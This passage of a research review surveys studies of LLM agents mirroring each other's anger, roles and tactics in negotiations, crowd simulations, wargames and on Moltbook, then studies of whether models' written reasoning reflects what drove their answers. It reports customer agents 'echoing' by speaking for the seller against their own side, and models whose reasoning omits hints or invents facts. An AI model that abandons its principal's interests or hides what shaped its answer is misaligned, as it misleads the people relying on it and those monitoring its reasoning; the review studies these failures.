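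GPT-4o reads the earlier messages before it scores the latest one, so an angry message may raise the score of a fairly neutral reply. Researchers could check this by scoring every reply again without its context. They could then pair each message with the one before it and account for how angry the writer already was, which would measure reaction more directly than comparing two average curves.

### Pairs of models in the same dispute

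In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) gave the jersey dispute to pairs of agents in self-play. They ran 250 disputes with each of four models, which newer models have since replaced, and compared them with 248 human disputes from KODIS. Each agent's prompt described its personality in 15 adjectives, which the researchers sampled to match the human participants' personalities. A small pretrained classifier scored the anger in each message from 0 to 1.

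The study measures total anger as the area under each dialogue's anger curve, adjusted for length, which is roughly the average anger per message. It also compares the shapes of the curves with dynamic time warping, which stretches two curves in time to align them as closely as possible and then measures the remaining difference. Two human curves were 0.86 apart on average. The last column shows how much farther than this a model's curves were from human ones.

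| Pairs | Average anger | Ended in a walk-away | Extra distance from human curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 13% | |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 22% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 18% | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.50 | 53% | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0% | 0.36 |

Every model scored higher for anger than people did, but across these models an angry tone is a poor predictor of whether talks will collapse. Claude scored more than twice as high as people, yet its agents almost never walked away. Gemini's agents walked away from more than half of their disputes, though their messages were only slightly angrier than GPT-4.1's.

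Neither the time warping distance nor the total anger score shows whether one agent was reacting to the other's anger. Time warping compares a curve from one conversation with a curve from another. Suppose the scores in two dialogues both run 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6. In one, each agent replies slightly more mildly than it was addressed, while in the other, each agent cools down at its own pace regardless of what its counterpart says. The distance between the two curves is zero, and the total anger is the same.

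Model pairs also differed less from one another than human pairs did, although GPT-4.1 and Claude varied more than the other two models. Agents that start from nearly the same prompt will produce similar curves whether or not they react to each other, so this similarity between dialogues is not evidence of mirroring within them. It also makes reactions harder to measure. If almost every buyer opens with the same level of anger, researchers can't see how sellers would have answered a calmer one.

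Kwon and colleagues print one Claude dialogue with its scores, and its first four exchanges look like mirroring in one direction:

| Exchange | Buyer's anger | Anger of the seller's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The seller's score rises and falls with the buyer's, but the buyer's score doesn't follow the seller's. It drops to 0.30 after a seller reply that scored 0.90 and jumps to 0.87 after one that scored 0.15.

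However, the messages cast doubt on the scores. In the message that scored 0.87, the buyer thanks the seller for offering to remove the review, gives up the refund and says "please" when asking for an apology. The classifier may be responding to mentions of the grievance as much as to tone. If so, the scores match partly because both agents were discussing the same insult, and the models' high averages could come from agents that politely restate their complaint in every message.

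A separate measure in the study does compare one speaker with the other. It measures how similar the wording of each message is to the partner's next few messages, correcting for how similar the two sides' words are throughout the dialogue. People averaged 0.311, and the models' averages differed from that by only 0.004 to 0.014, so models adopted each other's vocabulary about as much as people did. But the measure doesn't capture anger, and wording can also converge because both sides are discussing the same terms or because an agent slips out of its role as buyer or seller.

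### Replies to the previous turn

A second study of the jersey dispute, *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring reactions. It used GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, again with personalities that matched the human sample. GPT-4o labeled each statement by type. Proposals, concessions, and remarks about needs or shared goals counted as cooperative. Threats, accusations, and appeals to rules or fairness counted as competitive. The labels were 81% accurate on a human-checked test set.

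The researchers then counted how often each side replied competitively to a competitive turn (competitive reciprocity), competitively to a non-competitive turn (escalation), and non-competitively to a competitive turn (de-escalation). Overall, people returned competition more often than the models did, while the models returned cooperation more consistently. GPT-4o mini escalated most often, and Claude de-escalated most often. The same Claude model's messages had scored highest for anger in the earlier comparison, so either its tone was much harsher than its tactics or the anger classifier misjudged its tone.

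The models' cooperative replies are partly due to the prompt, which required agents to include a compromise or concession whenever they rejected an offer. An agent that followed this instruction would often appear to answer one concession with another.

Competitive reciprocity, like Payne's counts of how often rivals stepped down, has to be compared with a baseline. Here the baseline is the escalation rate, and subtracting it leaves the part of competitive reciprocity that depends on what the partner did.

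After this subtraction, human sellers appear more competitive overall than human buyers, but they reacted about as strongly to competitive turns. In the study's regressions, sellers answered competitive turns competitively about 17 percentage points more often than buyers did, and the gap was also about 17 points for *non-competitive* turns. Sellers were probably more competitive because their story includes a no-refund policy, and citing a policy counts as competitive. Human sellers appealed to rules far more than buyers did and made slightly fewer threats. For GPT-4o mini, the two gaps were 27 and 22 points, so most of the difference again reflected sellers being more competitive overall. For Gemini and Claude, the first gap was about twice the second, so agents playing the seller may also have reacted more strongly to competitive turns.

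Assigning personalities makes it possible to change one live agent without changing its partner's prompt, which the wargame experiments did not do. The researchers drew each side's personality at random, so we can measure how an agent's threats and accusations change when its *partner* is more agreeable. In the table, threats are a percentage of everything an agent did, and each change is for one unit on the agreeableness scale.

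| Model | Effect of the agent's own agreeableness on its threats | Effect of its partner's agreeableness on its threats | Implied reaction slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −1.36 points | −0.10 points | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −1.75 points | −0.24 points | 0.14 |

Making one side more agreeable reduced its own threats but had almost no effect on the other side's. The effects in the middle column are small enough to be chance, and even at the far end of their margins of error the slopes would be only about 0.45 and 0.4, well below the 1 of exact copying. (Agreeableness did not noticeably change how often Gemini made threats, so Gemini can't be tested this way.)

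These estimates could be too low. In all three models, agreeable agents got worse settlements, and a partner that reasons about payoffs may press harder on an agent that gives way, which would offset any tendency to copy a gentler tone. The estimates also average over whole dialogues, so they could miss a sharp reply if the tone softened a turn later.

By contrast, all three models returned concessions more often when the partner's prompt made it agreeable, by 1.8 to 2.5 points for each unit of agreeableness. The researchers found no such effect in people. The agents seem to be rewarding a friendly partner, but the instruction to include a compromise with every rejection also affects this measure.

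### Angry buyers and falling prices

*Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) prompted agents to show anger, which had arisen unprompted in the jersey studies. A buyer and a seller haggled over the price of 350 real products, from groceries to houses. Each agent was either neutral or told to show anger, fear, sadness, surprise or happiness, which gives 36 combinations. Each of the five models negotiated only with a copy of itself. In half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so agents that obeyed their limits could reach a deal at most 50% of the time.

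| Buyer's emotion | Ended in a deal | Ended in a rejection | Average rounds | Fall in the seller's price per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.4% | 87% | 6.1 | 12.7% of list price |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 57% | 10.6 | 6.3% |
| Happy | 28.9% | 30% | 13.6 | 4.5% |

The remaining negotiations ran out of rounds. Buyer anger almost eliminated deals in all five models. The full prompt also instructed angry agents to respond firmly and resist discount requests, so it covered bargaining as well as tone. But when Luca and colleagues removed these instructions and left only the emotion, angry buyers still made deals only 0.4% of the time.

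The last column shows that sellers' prices fell more per round with angry buyers, but most of the difference seems to come from the length of the talks. The study divides the total fall in price by the number of rounds, and negotiations with angry buyers were short. Multiplying the average fall per round by the average number of rounds gives a total only about 15% larger with angry buyers than with neutral ones. This correction is rough, because a product of averages isn't the average total.

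A seller's anger affected buyers too. Neutral buyers reached a deal with neutral sellers 16.4% of the time and with angry sellers 7.6% of the time. The difference may be due to the angry sellers' tone or to their prices. In the deals that closed, averaged over all buyers, angry sellers gave a discount of about 8%, compared with 16% from neutral sellers.

The study therefore offers some evidence that one side's anger changes the other's offers and willingness to settle, but it doesn't measure whether anger changes the other's tone. Seven people checked whether the agents' messages conveyed the emotions in their prompts, and agreed with the assigned emotion 72% to 86% of the time. Researchers could use the same dialogues to study tone by comparing how angry neutrally prompted sellers sounded in messages to angry buyers and in messages to neutral buyers.

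### When anger is a tactic

An agent may write an angry message because it expects anger to work. According to research that Hale and colleagues review, people who haggle over a deal often take anger as a sign that the other side has reached its limit, and concede. In disputes, anger tends to provoke retaliation. An agent that expected these reactions and chose its tone accordingly might turn angry with a calm partner while haggling and stay calm with an angry partner in a dispute. An agent that copied its partner's tone would stay calm in the first case and turn angry in the second.

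The bonus in KODIS gives a rough idea of how much more an angry participant would have to win for anger to be worthwhile. Of the disputes in which participants reported the least frustration, 6% failed, compared with 33% in the most frustrated quarter. Assume that a settled dispute pays $1.50, the average bonus mentioned in the recruitment notice, and a failed one pays $0.70. If anger caused the whole difference in failure rates, a calm participant could expect about $1.45 per dispute, and an angry one would have to win $1.82 in each settled dispute to do as well.

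Anger didn't help buyers in the price negotiations either, even though these were deals rather than disputes. Happy buyers got about 10% off the list price in 29% of negotiations, an expected discount of roughly 3%. Angry buyers made so few deals that their expected discount was practically zero. An agent that had learned about anger from human deal-making would have badly misjudged how these sellers, or its own instructions to be angry, would affect the outcome.

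*EmoMAS* (Long, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes a negotiator that selects an emotion for each message before writing it. In one test, it works for a creditor and tries to agree on a repayment plan with a debtor. Three components recommend emotions. One consults a table of payoffs, one learns from rewards, and one is a language model that judges which emotion would be psychologically plausible. The system then weights their recommendations by how reliable each component has been.

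The payoff component cooperates after joy, surprise or a neutral message and becomes cautious after anger, disgust or fear. Long and colleagues chose this rule over tit-for-tat to avoid escalation. They call it win-stay, lose-shift, but as they describe it, it responds to the debtor's emotion rather than the agent's own last payoff, so it is closer to a muted form of reciprocity. With GPT-4o mini, using this component alone raised the success rate in debt negotiations from 90% to 95% but lowered it in surgery-scheduling negotiations from 86% to 45%. The full system reached 100% and 84%, respectively.

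The designers know why this agent's tone changes when the debtor gets angry, because they wrote the rule. Someone who read only the messages could easily attribute the change to copying.

### Crossing tone with offer

Harsh offers usually come with harsh wording, so researchers can't tell from ordinary dialogues whether an agent is responding to the offer or to the tone. They could separate the two by writing messages themselves that pair harsh and mild offers with harsh and mild wording, in all four combinations.

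Suppose a seller agent reads a fixed dialogue that ends with one of four messages from the buyer. In the generous versions, the buyer has taken down the bad review of the shop. In the harsh versions, the buyer will leave it up for good. Each version comes in calm wording and in hostile wording that calls the seller a crook. The researchers score the anger of the seller's reply and record how much of the $75 it offers to refund. These are invented results:

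| Buyer's message | Anger of the reply | Refund offered |
|---|---|---|
| Calm and generous | 0.10 | $40 |
| Calm and harsh | 0.30 | $20 |
| Hostile and generous | 0.50 | $38 |
| Hostile and harsh | 0.70 | $18 |

To find the effect of tone, we average the two hostile rows and subtract the average of the two calm ones. Hostile wording raises the reply's anger by 0.40 and reduces the refund by $2. The same comparison between the harsh and generous rows shows that a harsh offer raises anger by 0.20 and reduces the refund by $20. Tone therefore has the larger effect on this seller's anger, and the offer has the larger effect on its refund. Ordinary dialogues mostly supply cases like the first and last rows. With only those two rows, we would see anger rise by 0.60 and the refund fall by $22, but we couldn't tell how much of either change was due to tone.

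The pattern in the third row does sometimes occur between people. In a dialogue that Hale and colleagues print, the buyer begins by asking the seller to remove a bad review. Several turns later, the seller accuses the buyer of lying, threatens to warn other sellers, refuses any refund, and then offers to remove the review if the buyer does the same. The buyer answers with an insult, and the dispute ends in a walk-away. The buyer may have been reacting to the seller's tone or, just as plausibly, to the offer itself, which was only partly generous because it came without a refund.

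Even a clear effect of tone wouldn't prove copying, because a seller might take hostile wording as a sign that the buyer will cause more trouble and answer sharply to discourage it. Researchers can remove this motive by telling the seller that its reply ends the dispute, that the buyer's decision about the review is final, and that nobody will see the wording of the reply. Neither sharp words nor a refund can then gain the seller anything, so a seller that reasons only from its own payoffs should offer $0 in every row. If refunds still rise after a generous message, the seller is either reciprocating the buyer's generosity or copying it.

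If hostile wording still draws an angrier reply, the remaining explanations are copying and a norm of returning insults. A fifth message, in which a calm buyer quotes a stranger's furious review of a different shop, could distinguish between them. The seller's prompt would then contain angry words, but nobody would have insulted the seller. Copying should still make the seller's reply angrier than its reply to an ordinary calm message, but a norm of returning insults should not, because there is no insult to return.

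The test would take little compute, because each run needs only one reply. If the anger of replies typically varies by about 0.3 around its average, 70 replies to each of the four main messages would usually be enough to detect an effect of tone as small as 0.1. People should also score some of the replies, because a classifier gave a high anger score to a message that said "please".

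## Copying that serves no strategic purpose

Agents in a wargame or a dispute usually have some reason to match their opponent, so copying is hard to prove. The evidence is clearer when neither an agent's goal nor a norm of reciprocity can explain why it becomes like its partner. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) describe such a failure in simulated sales. They say an agent echoes when it drops its assigned role and takes on its partner's.

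### A customer that talks like the hotel

Researchers at Salesforce paired customer agents with seller agents to book hotel rooms, buy cars or order industrial supplies. They combined 22 versions of the customer (some the same model with different reasoning settings) with three versions of the seller. These 66 configurations produced more than 2,500 conversations.

The researchers prompted each agent to maximize a score. In the published hotel prompt, the customer gains a point for every dollar the nightly rate is below $150, loses a point for every dollar above, and gains 3 points for an optional extra such as late checkout.

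In one conversation, the hotel offered late checkout for another $20, which brought the price to $160, and asked whether the customer wanted to go ahead. Under the printed rules, the customer should have refused, because the room alone, at $140, earns 10 points for its price, while the room with late checkout earns −10 + 3 = −7. But the customer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, replied, "I've saved that offer for you." It read the details of the room back to the hotel and asked whether it could help with anything else, or whether the hotel would like to finalize the booking. The hotel booked the room at $160.

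The customer had nothing to gain by speaking for the hotel, and no norm of returning favors required it. Echoing is therefore the clearest evidence so far that agents copy without a motive.

It is less clear whether echoing hurts the agent. A customer that stayed in its role might also have accepted the $160, and Shekkizhar and colleagues don't report whether customers that echoed paid more. In one car sale, echoing helped the buyer. The dealer asked $35,500, plus $500 for a backup camera. The buyer answered as if it were the dealer, offering to include the camera for a total of $35,000, and the dealer agreed.

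The rate of echoing varied widely by model. Echoing occurred in 64% to 73% of conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the customer, depending on what was for sale, compared with 17% to 58% for GPT-4o and 2% to 10% for GPT-5. In a fourth setting, a medical consultation, most models never echoed, but one Gemini agent playing the patient told its doctor that "your diabetes" might be poorly controlled.

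Reasoning made little difference. Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% for those that did not, and the rate was nearly the same at low (32.7%) and high (32.9%) reasoning effort. If agents echoed because they had miscalculated their scores, more reasoning should have reduced the echoing. Gemini 2.5 Flash also kept echoing at about the same rate when its prompt said it represented only the customer's interests.

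These rates depend on GPT-4o's judgments of whether an agent spoke out of role in each completed conversation. Those judgments matched human reviewers' on 91% of 150 conversations. On another sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of conversations, while three other models found it in 38% to 46%.

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average and became more likely as a conversation went on, perhaps because the partner's words gain influence as they accumulate in the prompt. Conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so it usually began near the end, when somebody has to confirm the deal. This could also explain the pattern, because confirming a deal is normally the seller's job and a customer that tries to do it will sound like a seller.

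### Copying the partner or returning to a default role

Agents playing customers echoed more often than agents playing sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train models mostly to serve customers. An agent playing a customer may therefore slip back into the role of a helpful assistant whatever its partner says, in which case its echoing is not a reaction to the partner.

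The comparison between customers and sellers isn't entirely fair, though. The sellers ran on only three model configurations, none of them Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge's instructions for hotel conversations also list many signs of a customer talking like a hotel, but have no equivalent list for a hotel talking like a customer.

Some agents copy their partner's words too closely for a default assistant role to explain it. In another booking, the customer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave its name as John Smith. The hotel confirmed the reservation with "You're all set, Mr. Smith!" The customer replied, "You are all set, Mr. Smith!", repeated the details, and said it looked forward to welcoming the hotel as a guest. A default assistant role might explain why the customer confirmed the booking, but not why it called the hotel by its own name, Mr. Smith.

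Researchers could test the two explanations by pairing two agents that both play customers, with no seller. An agent that copies its partner would keep talking like a customer, while one that falls back on its training would start offering rooms.

The most effective remedy changed only the format of the replies. Shekkizhar and colleagues made each agent state its role in one field immediately before writing its message in another, and passed only the message to the partner. Echoing fell to 9%, although the payoffs and the partner were the same as before. The drop is probably smaller than a comparison with the earlier averages suggests, because the researchers tested this format only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models and left out the Gemini models, which included the model that echoed most.

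An earlier remedy failed. Every few turns, the software added a reminder of the agent's role to the end of one of the agent's past messages, under the heading "Internal reassertion of my identity instruction". One customer agent then told the hotel that its reservation was confirmed, and ended the message with the same heading and the sentence "You are a customer agent." It had copied the reminder's form from its own record but ignored the instruction to act as a customer.

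Echoing may reduce conflict, because a customer that talks like the hotel has stopped bargaining with it. If Belmar began to speak for Arden in talks over the strait, it would stop pressing its own claim, and hostility would fall even though the dispute remained unsettled. Shekkizhar and colleagues can't show whether echoing makes agreement more likely, because they looked for echoing only in the 93% of conversations that ended successfully. Their hotel prompts also told both sides to be friendly, so the agents had little hostility to copy. An agent facing a threatening partner might adopt the threats instead of the partner's point of view.

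### Alarm in a simulated crowd

Emotions can also spread between agents that have nothing to gain from each other. Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, had language models play people in a moving crowd. About every three seconds, each agent received a prompt describing its personality, its mood and its neighbours' visible behaviour. The model returned two numbers between −1 and 1, one for how pleasant the person's feelings were and one for how agitated the person was. It also chose a facial expression, a gesture, a sound and a way of moving, which the neighbours could then perceive. The software had no rule that passed feelings from one agent to another. An agent counted as alarmed when its pleasantness was below 0 and its agitation above 0.35.

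In the main test, 26 agents stood in a lane 80 metres long, and four of them at one end started in a panic. The prompt mentioned no danger. Alarm travelled down the lane at about a metre per second and weakened as it spread. Of the agents within 12 metres of the four, 97% became alarmed at some point, compared with 15% in the farthest group.

Durupinar then hid some of the signals while the agents kept producing them. The table shows how often the other 22 agents were alarmed.

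| What agents could perceive of each other | Alarmed |
|---|---|
| All signals | 60% |
| Voices only | 48% |
| Gestures only | 31% |
| Movement only | 17% |
| Faces only | 16% |
| No signals | 9% |

Each version used the same 20 crowds, so the 51-point difference between the first and last rows must come from agents reacting to one another.

The evidence was weaker in a second scene, where the agents were in a building with a siren sounding. Agents with alarmed neighbours were more alarmed themselves. But when Durupinar allowed for differences between runs and for the general rise in alarm over time, the neighbours' alarm no longer predicted how an agent's mood would change next. The agents may have been responding to the siren rather than to each other.

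Alarm fell slightly when Durupinar replaced some of the 24 agents in the building with calm, well-organized ones, which called out reassurance almost constantly. The other agents were alarmed 77% of the time with no calm agents, 75% with two and 69% with four. Part of this drop may have occurred because each replacement also removed an agent that could have spread alarm. Replacing the same agents with silent bystanders would show how much the reassurance contributed.

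Anger spread less predictably than alarm. In a third scene, 18 agents had to pass through a narrow gate, and up to four of them were angry provocateurs. The table shows how often the other agents displayed anger or fear.

| Crowd | Anger, no provocateurs | Anger, four provocateurs | Fear, no provocateurs | Fear, four provocateurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 14% | 30% | 45% |
| Disagreeable | 31% | 54% | 3% | 18% |

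The ordinary crowd mostly became more afraid. If the agents had only copied what they saw, anger should have risen by similar amounts in both crowds. In a crisis simulation, the description of a leader's personality could likewise determine whether an agent answers hostility with hostility or backs away.

Durupinar calls this process appraisal, not mimicry, because the same sight affected agents differently depending on their personalities. An agent playing a sensible person would also have reason to be alarmed by screaming, since it may mean someone has seen a danger. The crowd's behavior is therefore weaker evidence of pure copying than the hotel bookings. Telling the agents that the four panicking people are actors rehearsing a scene would help test for copying. An agent that copies should still become alarmed, even though the screams no longer suggest danger.

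These results all come from one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When Durupinar repeated the lane test with GPT-4o mini, none of the other agents became alarmed in 20 runs. However, the four agents that were supposed to panic displayed alarm only 3% of the time, compared with 98% for Gemini, so the others had almost no alarm to copy. In a separate test with single replies, GPT-4o mini reacted to a description of an alarmed crowd strongly enough to count as alarmed itself, so it might have copied the panic of more expressive neighbours.

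Self-play in wargames can also miss retaliation, because a model that never attacks first against its own copy may still retaliate when a different model attacks it.

### Hostile posts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit, opened in January 2026. AI agents write the posts and comments, and people can only read them. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected the site's first month of activity, with about 1 million posts and 3 million comments from 148,000 agents. A language model labelled a text as conflict if it contained confrontational, insulting or offensive language aimed at someone else. Disagreement alone did not count.

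Conflict was about as common in Moltbook posts as in a sample of Reddit posts, but much rarer in Moltbook comments than in Reddit comments. Agents also expressed more joy and trust, and less anger, than people did.

Most hostile comments on Moltbook received no reply, and most of the replies they did receive were neutral. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents prefer to disengage from hostility. But agents rarely replied to comments of any kind, and the researchers found that only 0.5% of conversations reached a reply to a reply. The lack of replies therefore supports their conclusion only if hostile comments go unanswered more often than friendly ones.

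Hostility did cluster within threads:

| Start of the thread | Later comments in conflict, after a calm start | After a hostile start |
|---|---|---|
| The post | 3.6% | 13.7% |
| The first comment | 11.1% | 25.9% |

*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) covers 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments on Moltbook, up to May. Its classifier sorted texts into negative, neutral and positive, so the negative category includes gloom and criticism as well as insults. This table shows how the tone of replies depended on what the agents were replying to.

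| Replying to | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative text | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral text | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive text | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| All comments | 19.6% | 53.8% | 26.6% |

The agents matched negative tone to some extent. After a negative text, negative replies were about 10 points more common than across the whole site, and positive replies were about 10 points less common. The agents matched positive tone more strongly, with positive replies 18.5 points more common than usual after a positive text. Ben Chaabane and colleagues conclude that agents neutralize negativity, because more than half of the replies to negative texts were neutral. But neutral comments were just as common across the whole site (last row), so the agents probably didn't neutralize it.

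### What observation can't exclude

The posts and comments in a thread share a topic, and some topics make everyone angry, so these figures don't show that one agent's tone changed another's. On 9 February, agents published more than 356,000 automated posts for trading a digital token, 96% of all posts on Moltbook that day. Feng and colleagues found complaints about the token posts even in communities that had received none of them. If an agent complained angrily and others agreed just as angrily, they could all have been reacting to the spam.

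The comparison with Reddit has a similar problem, because agents and people discuss different things. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports that Moltbook's distinctive topics include AI systems themselves. It also had agents comment on the same posts that people had answered on Reddit. The agents were still less toxic than the people, but by a smaller margin than on Moltbook. Topics therefore can't explain the whole difference in toxicity, but this result doesn't show whether agents copy each other.

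People may also cause some of the hostility. Many agents have identifiable human owners, and Feng and colleagues cite an analysis in which Ning Li traced many of Moltbook's viral episodes to people. If an owner tells an agent to start or join a quarrel, the resulting hostility has little to do with how the model reacts to other agents.

Finally, agents may choose which posts to answer. Suppose a small group of agents always replies with insults and all the others are always polite, so no agent adjusts its tone to the post it answers. The hostile group would still produce the rise from 3.6% to 13.7% if its members favoured hostile posts about four times as strongly as the polite agents did. Such a preference is plausible, because Ben chaabane and colleagues found that negative posts attracted 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. When they removed the most active tenth of agents, the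 share of negative replies to negative texts fell from 29.7% to 23.5%, so those agents account for some of the matching.

Researchers could remove the effect of agents that are always hostile by comparing each agent's replies to hostile posts with its replies to calm ones. They could also rule out shared topics as an explanation by varying the tone of a real thread's first comment while keeping its point.

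### Copying in the direction of agreement

The hotel bookings show that an agent can take on its partner's words and even its role without any strategic reason, but not that this makes simulated conflicts worse. Copying by itself can't raise hostility above its starting level, and it passes on friendliness as readily as threats. If agents copy, some friendly negotiations should become friendlier for the same reason that some hostile ones stay hostile. A study that examines only the games that escalated will miss these cases.

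Agents probably have more opportunity to lose their role in free conversation than in a wargame. In the wargame by Rivera and colleagues, the named moves and the list of actions make it clear to each agent which side it is on, much as the role field did in the hotel bookings. Disputes like the one over the jersey have no list of actions, so it is worth checking whether an apparent reconciliation there is really an agent losing its role.

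Researchers could check for echoing by removing the names from a transcript and asking readers which side wrote each message. If readers attribute the buyer's last messages to the seller, the agents may have agreed only because the buyer had stopped arguing for its own side.

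## What agents' written reasoning and internal activity show

Agents in wargames usually give a reason when they match an opponent's move. Suppose Belmar writes that an unanswered strike would invite another, then fires missiles at an Arden port. The argument may have guided the choice, in which case a different argument would have led to a different move. Or the record of Arden's strike may already have settled the choice, and Belmar wrote the argument to justify it.

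Neither the rationales that Payne quotes from the nuclear-crisis tournament nor the private reasoning in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* can settle whether agents are copying each other. Models that reasoned before answering echoed their partners almost as often as models that did not, so reasoning doesn't rule out copying.

### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Researchers often test written reasoning by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 models with publicly downloadable weights. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases in which it had changed their answer. Earlier research that Young cites found rates of 25% for Claude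 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

An opponent's move usually reaches an agent as a line in a log, which is less conspicuous than a hint in a question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models clues about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. When the clue came from a tool, all 15 models were less likely to write that they were tailoring their answer. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also disclosed this less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails.

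These studies measure whether an agent reports an influence in its written reasoning. In a crisis, Belmar will almost certainly mention Arden's strike in its reasoning, and it may say truthfully that it is striking because Arden did. But we still wouldn't know whether Belmar treated the strike as evidence of what Arden will do next or as an example to repeat.

Agents' stated reasons often match their behavior. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) compared GLM 5.3's choices in different cooperation settings with its full reasoning. In most settings, most of the change in behavior came from responses that cited the relevant reason, such as protecting a reputation when others could see the model's actions. But the model also treated one partner differently without clearly citing the relevant fact about that partner as the reason.

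### Answers that come before the reasoning

A language model's internal activity consists of the long lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text it processes. A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to predict something from that activity, such as the answer the model will give. If a probe can predict the answer before the model has written any reasoning, the reasoning may only be justifying that answer.

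In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes to predict, from internal activity, how five small models would answer four sets of two-option questions. On most sets, the probes scored above 0.9 before the reasoning began, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers altered the activity to push a model towards the opposite answer, the answer often changed. The models sometimes invented facts to support the new answer, as when one wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

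Deleting the reasoning changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. But on logic questions, where reasoning improved accuracy most, the probes scored only 0.69 to 0.88. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. On general-knowledge questions, the researchers could extract the final answer long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the text and the internal answer developed together, though less closely in GPT-OSS than in DeepSeek-R1.

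Belmar's argument is therefore more likely to guide the choice, rather than merely justify it, if the model has to work out what to do than if retaliating comes as easily as recalling a fact.

### Following a choice sentence by sentence

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* examined this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played 250 games of 30 rounds. Its prompt included the usual payoffs, the results of up to ten past rounds, the 70% chance of another round, and a question about which action best served the model's long-run interest.

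The model played 50 games against each of five programs. Whatever the model did, one program always held back, one always attacked and one chose at random. The fourth played tit-for-tat, and the fifth played grim, which holds back until the model attacks once and then attacks forever.

The researchers split the model's reasoning into sentences and interrupted it after each one to ask two multiple-choice questions, about which type of opponent it faced and which move it would make. They also asked before the first sentence, when the model had only the payoffs and the record to go on. Each time, they read the probability the model assigned to each option instead of having it write an answer. The table shows the average probability of attacking, calculated from their results. It leaves out grim because the best move against that program depends on whether the model has already attacked it.

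| Opponent | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always holds back | 27% | 83% |
| Always attacks | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 32% | 87% |
| Tit-for-tat | 29% | 65% |

The study never varied the payoffs, so it can't directly compare how well payoffs and the opponent's history predict the choice, but it does show that the model wasn't simply copying its opponent. After the opening round, a copier would never attack the program that always held back and would always attack the one that always attacked. The model's probability of attacking differed between the two by 7 percentage points before reasoning and 11 after it. Against the program that always held back, the probability of attacking after reasoning rose from 60% in the first ten rounds to 98% in the last ten, even as the record filled with peaceful moves, which fits payoff reasoning.

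The first column needs some caution. This model learned to reason before answering, so its choice without reasoning may be an artificial default.

Tit-for-tat was the one opponent in the table against which reasoning made the model play worse. When the game has a 70% chance of continuing after each round, always holding back against tit-for-tat earns 10 points on average, compared with 7.3 for always attacking. As mutual attacks accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for the program that always attacks. In 94.6% of the rounds in which it settled on the wrong opponent, it had correctly identified tit-for-tat earlier in its reasoning. The model may therefore have been choosing the best reply to an opponent it had misidentified, even though the resulting feud looks like two sides copying each other.

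The timing suggests that the text guided the choice. The agent's belief about its opponent typically settled 40% of the way through the reasoning against the program that always held back, and 88% of the way through against tit-for-tat. The choice of move typically settled only at 98%. Changes in belief also predicted later changes in the choice better than the reverse. However, the same sentences could have influenced both the belief and the choice. The researchers deleted individual sentences, but they measured the effect on the predicted wording of later sentences, not on the move.

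They also used a Jacobian lens, which estimates from internal activity which words a model is inclined to produce. In one round against tit-for-tat, the lens showed "exploit" and related words 605 tokens (words or parts of words) before the model wrote about exploitation. In 71% of all rounds, the lens showed words about punishment and retaliation, but the written reasoning contained none.

The lens doesn't show who is punishing whom. Punishment words were least common against the program that always attacked, appearing in 56% of reasoning segments, compared with 70% against tit-for-tat. If they reflected a wish to retaliate, they should have been more common against the program that always attacked. The model may instead have been anticipating retaliation from its opponent.

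### Steering beliefs about the opponent

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* tested the effect of changing models' internal activity. In its main experiments, three open-weight models answered with a single letter, without written reasoning. Steering a model's internal activity towards a different belief about its opponent's strategy moved its play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. Writing the belief into the prompt had a stronger effect.

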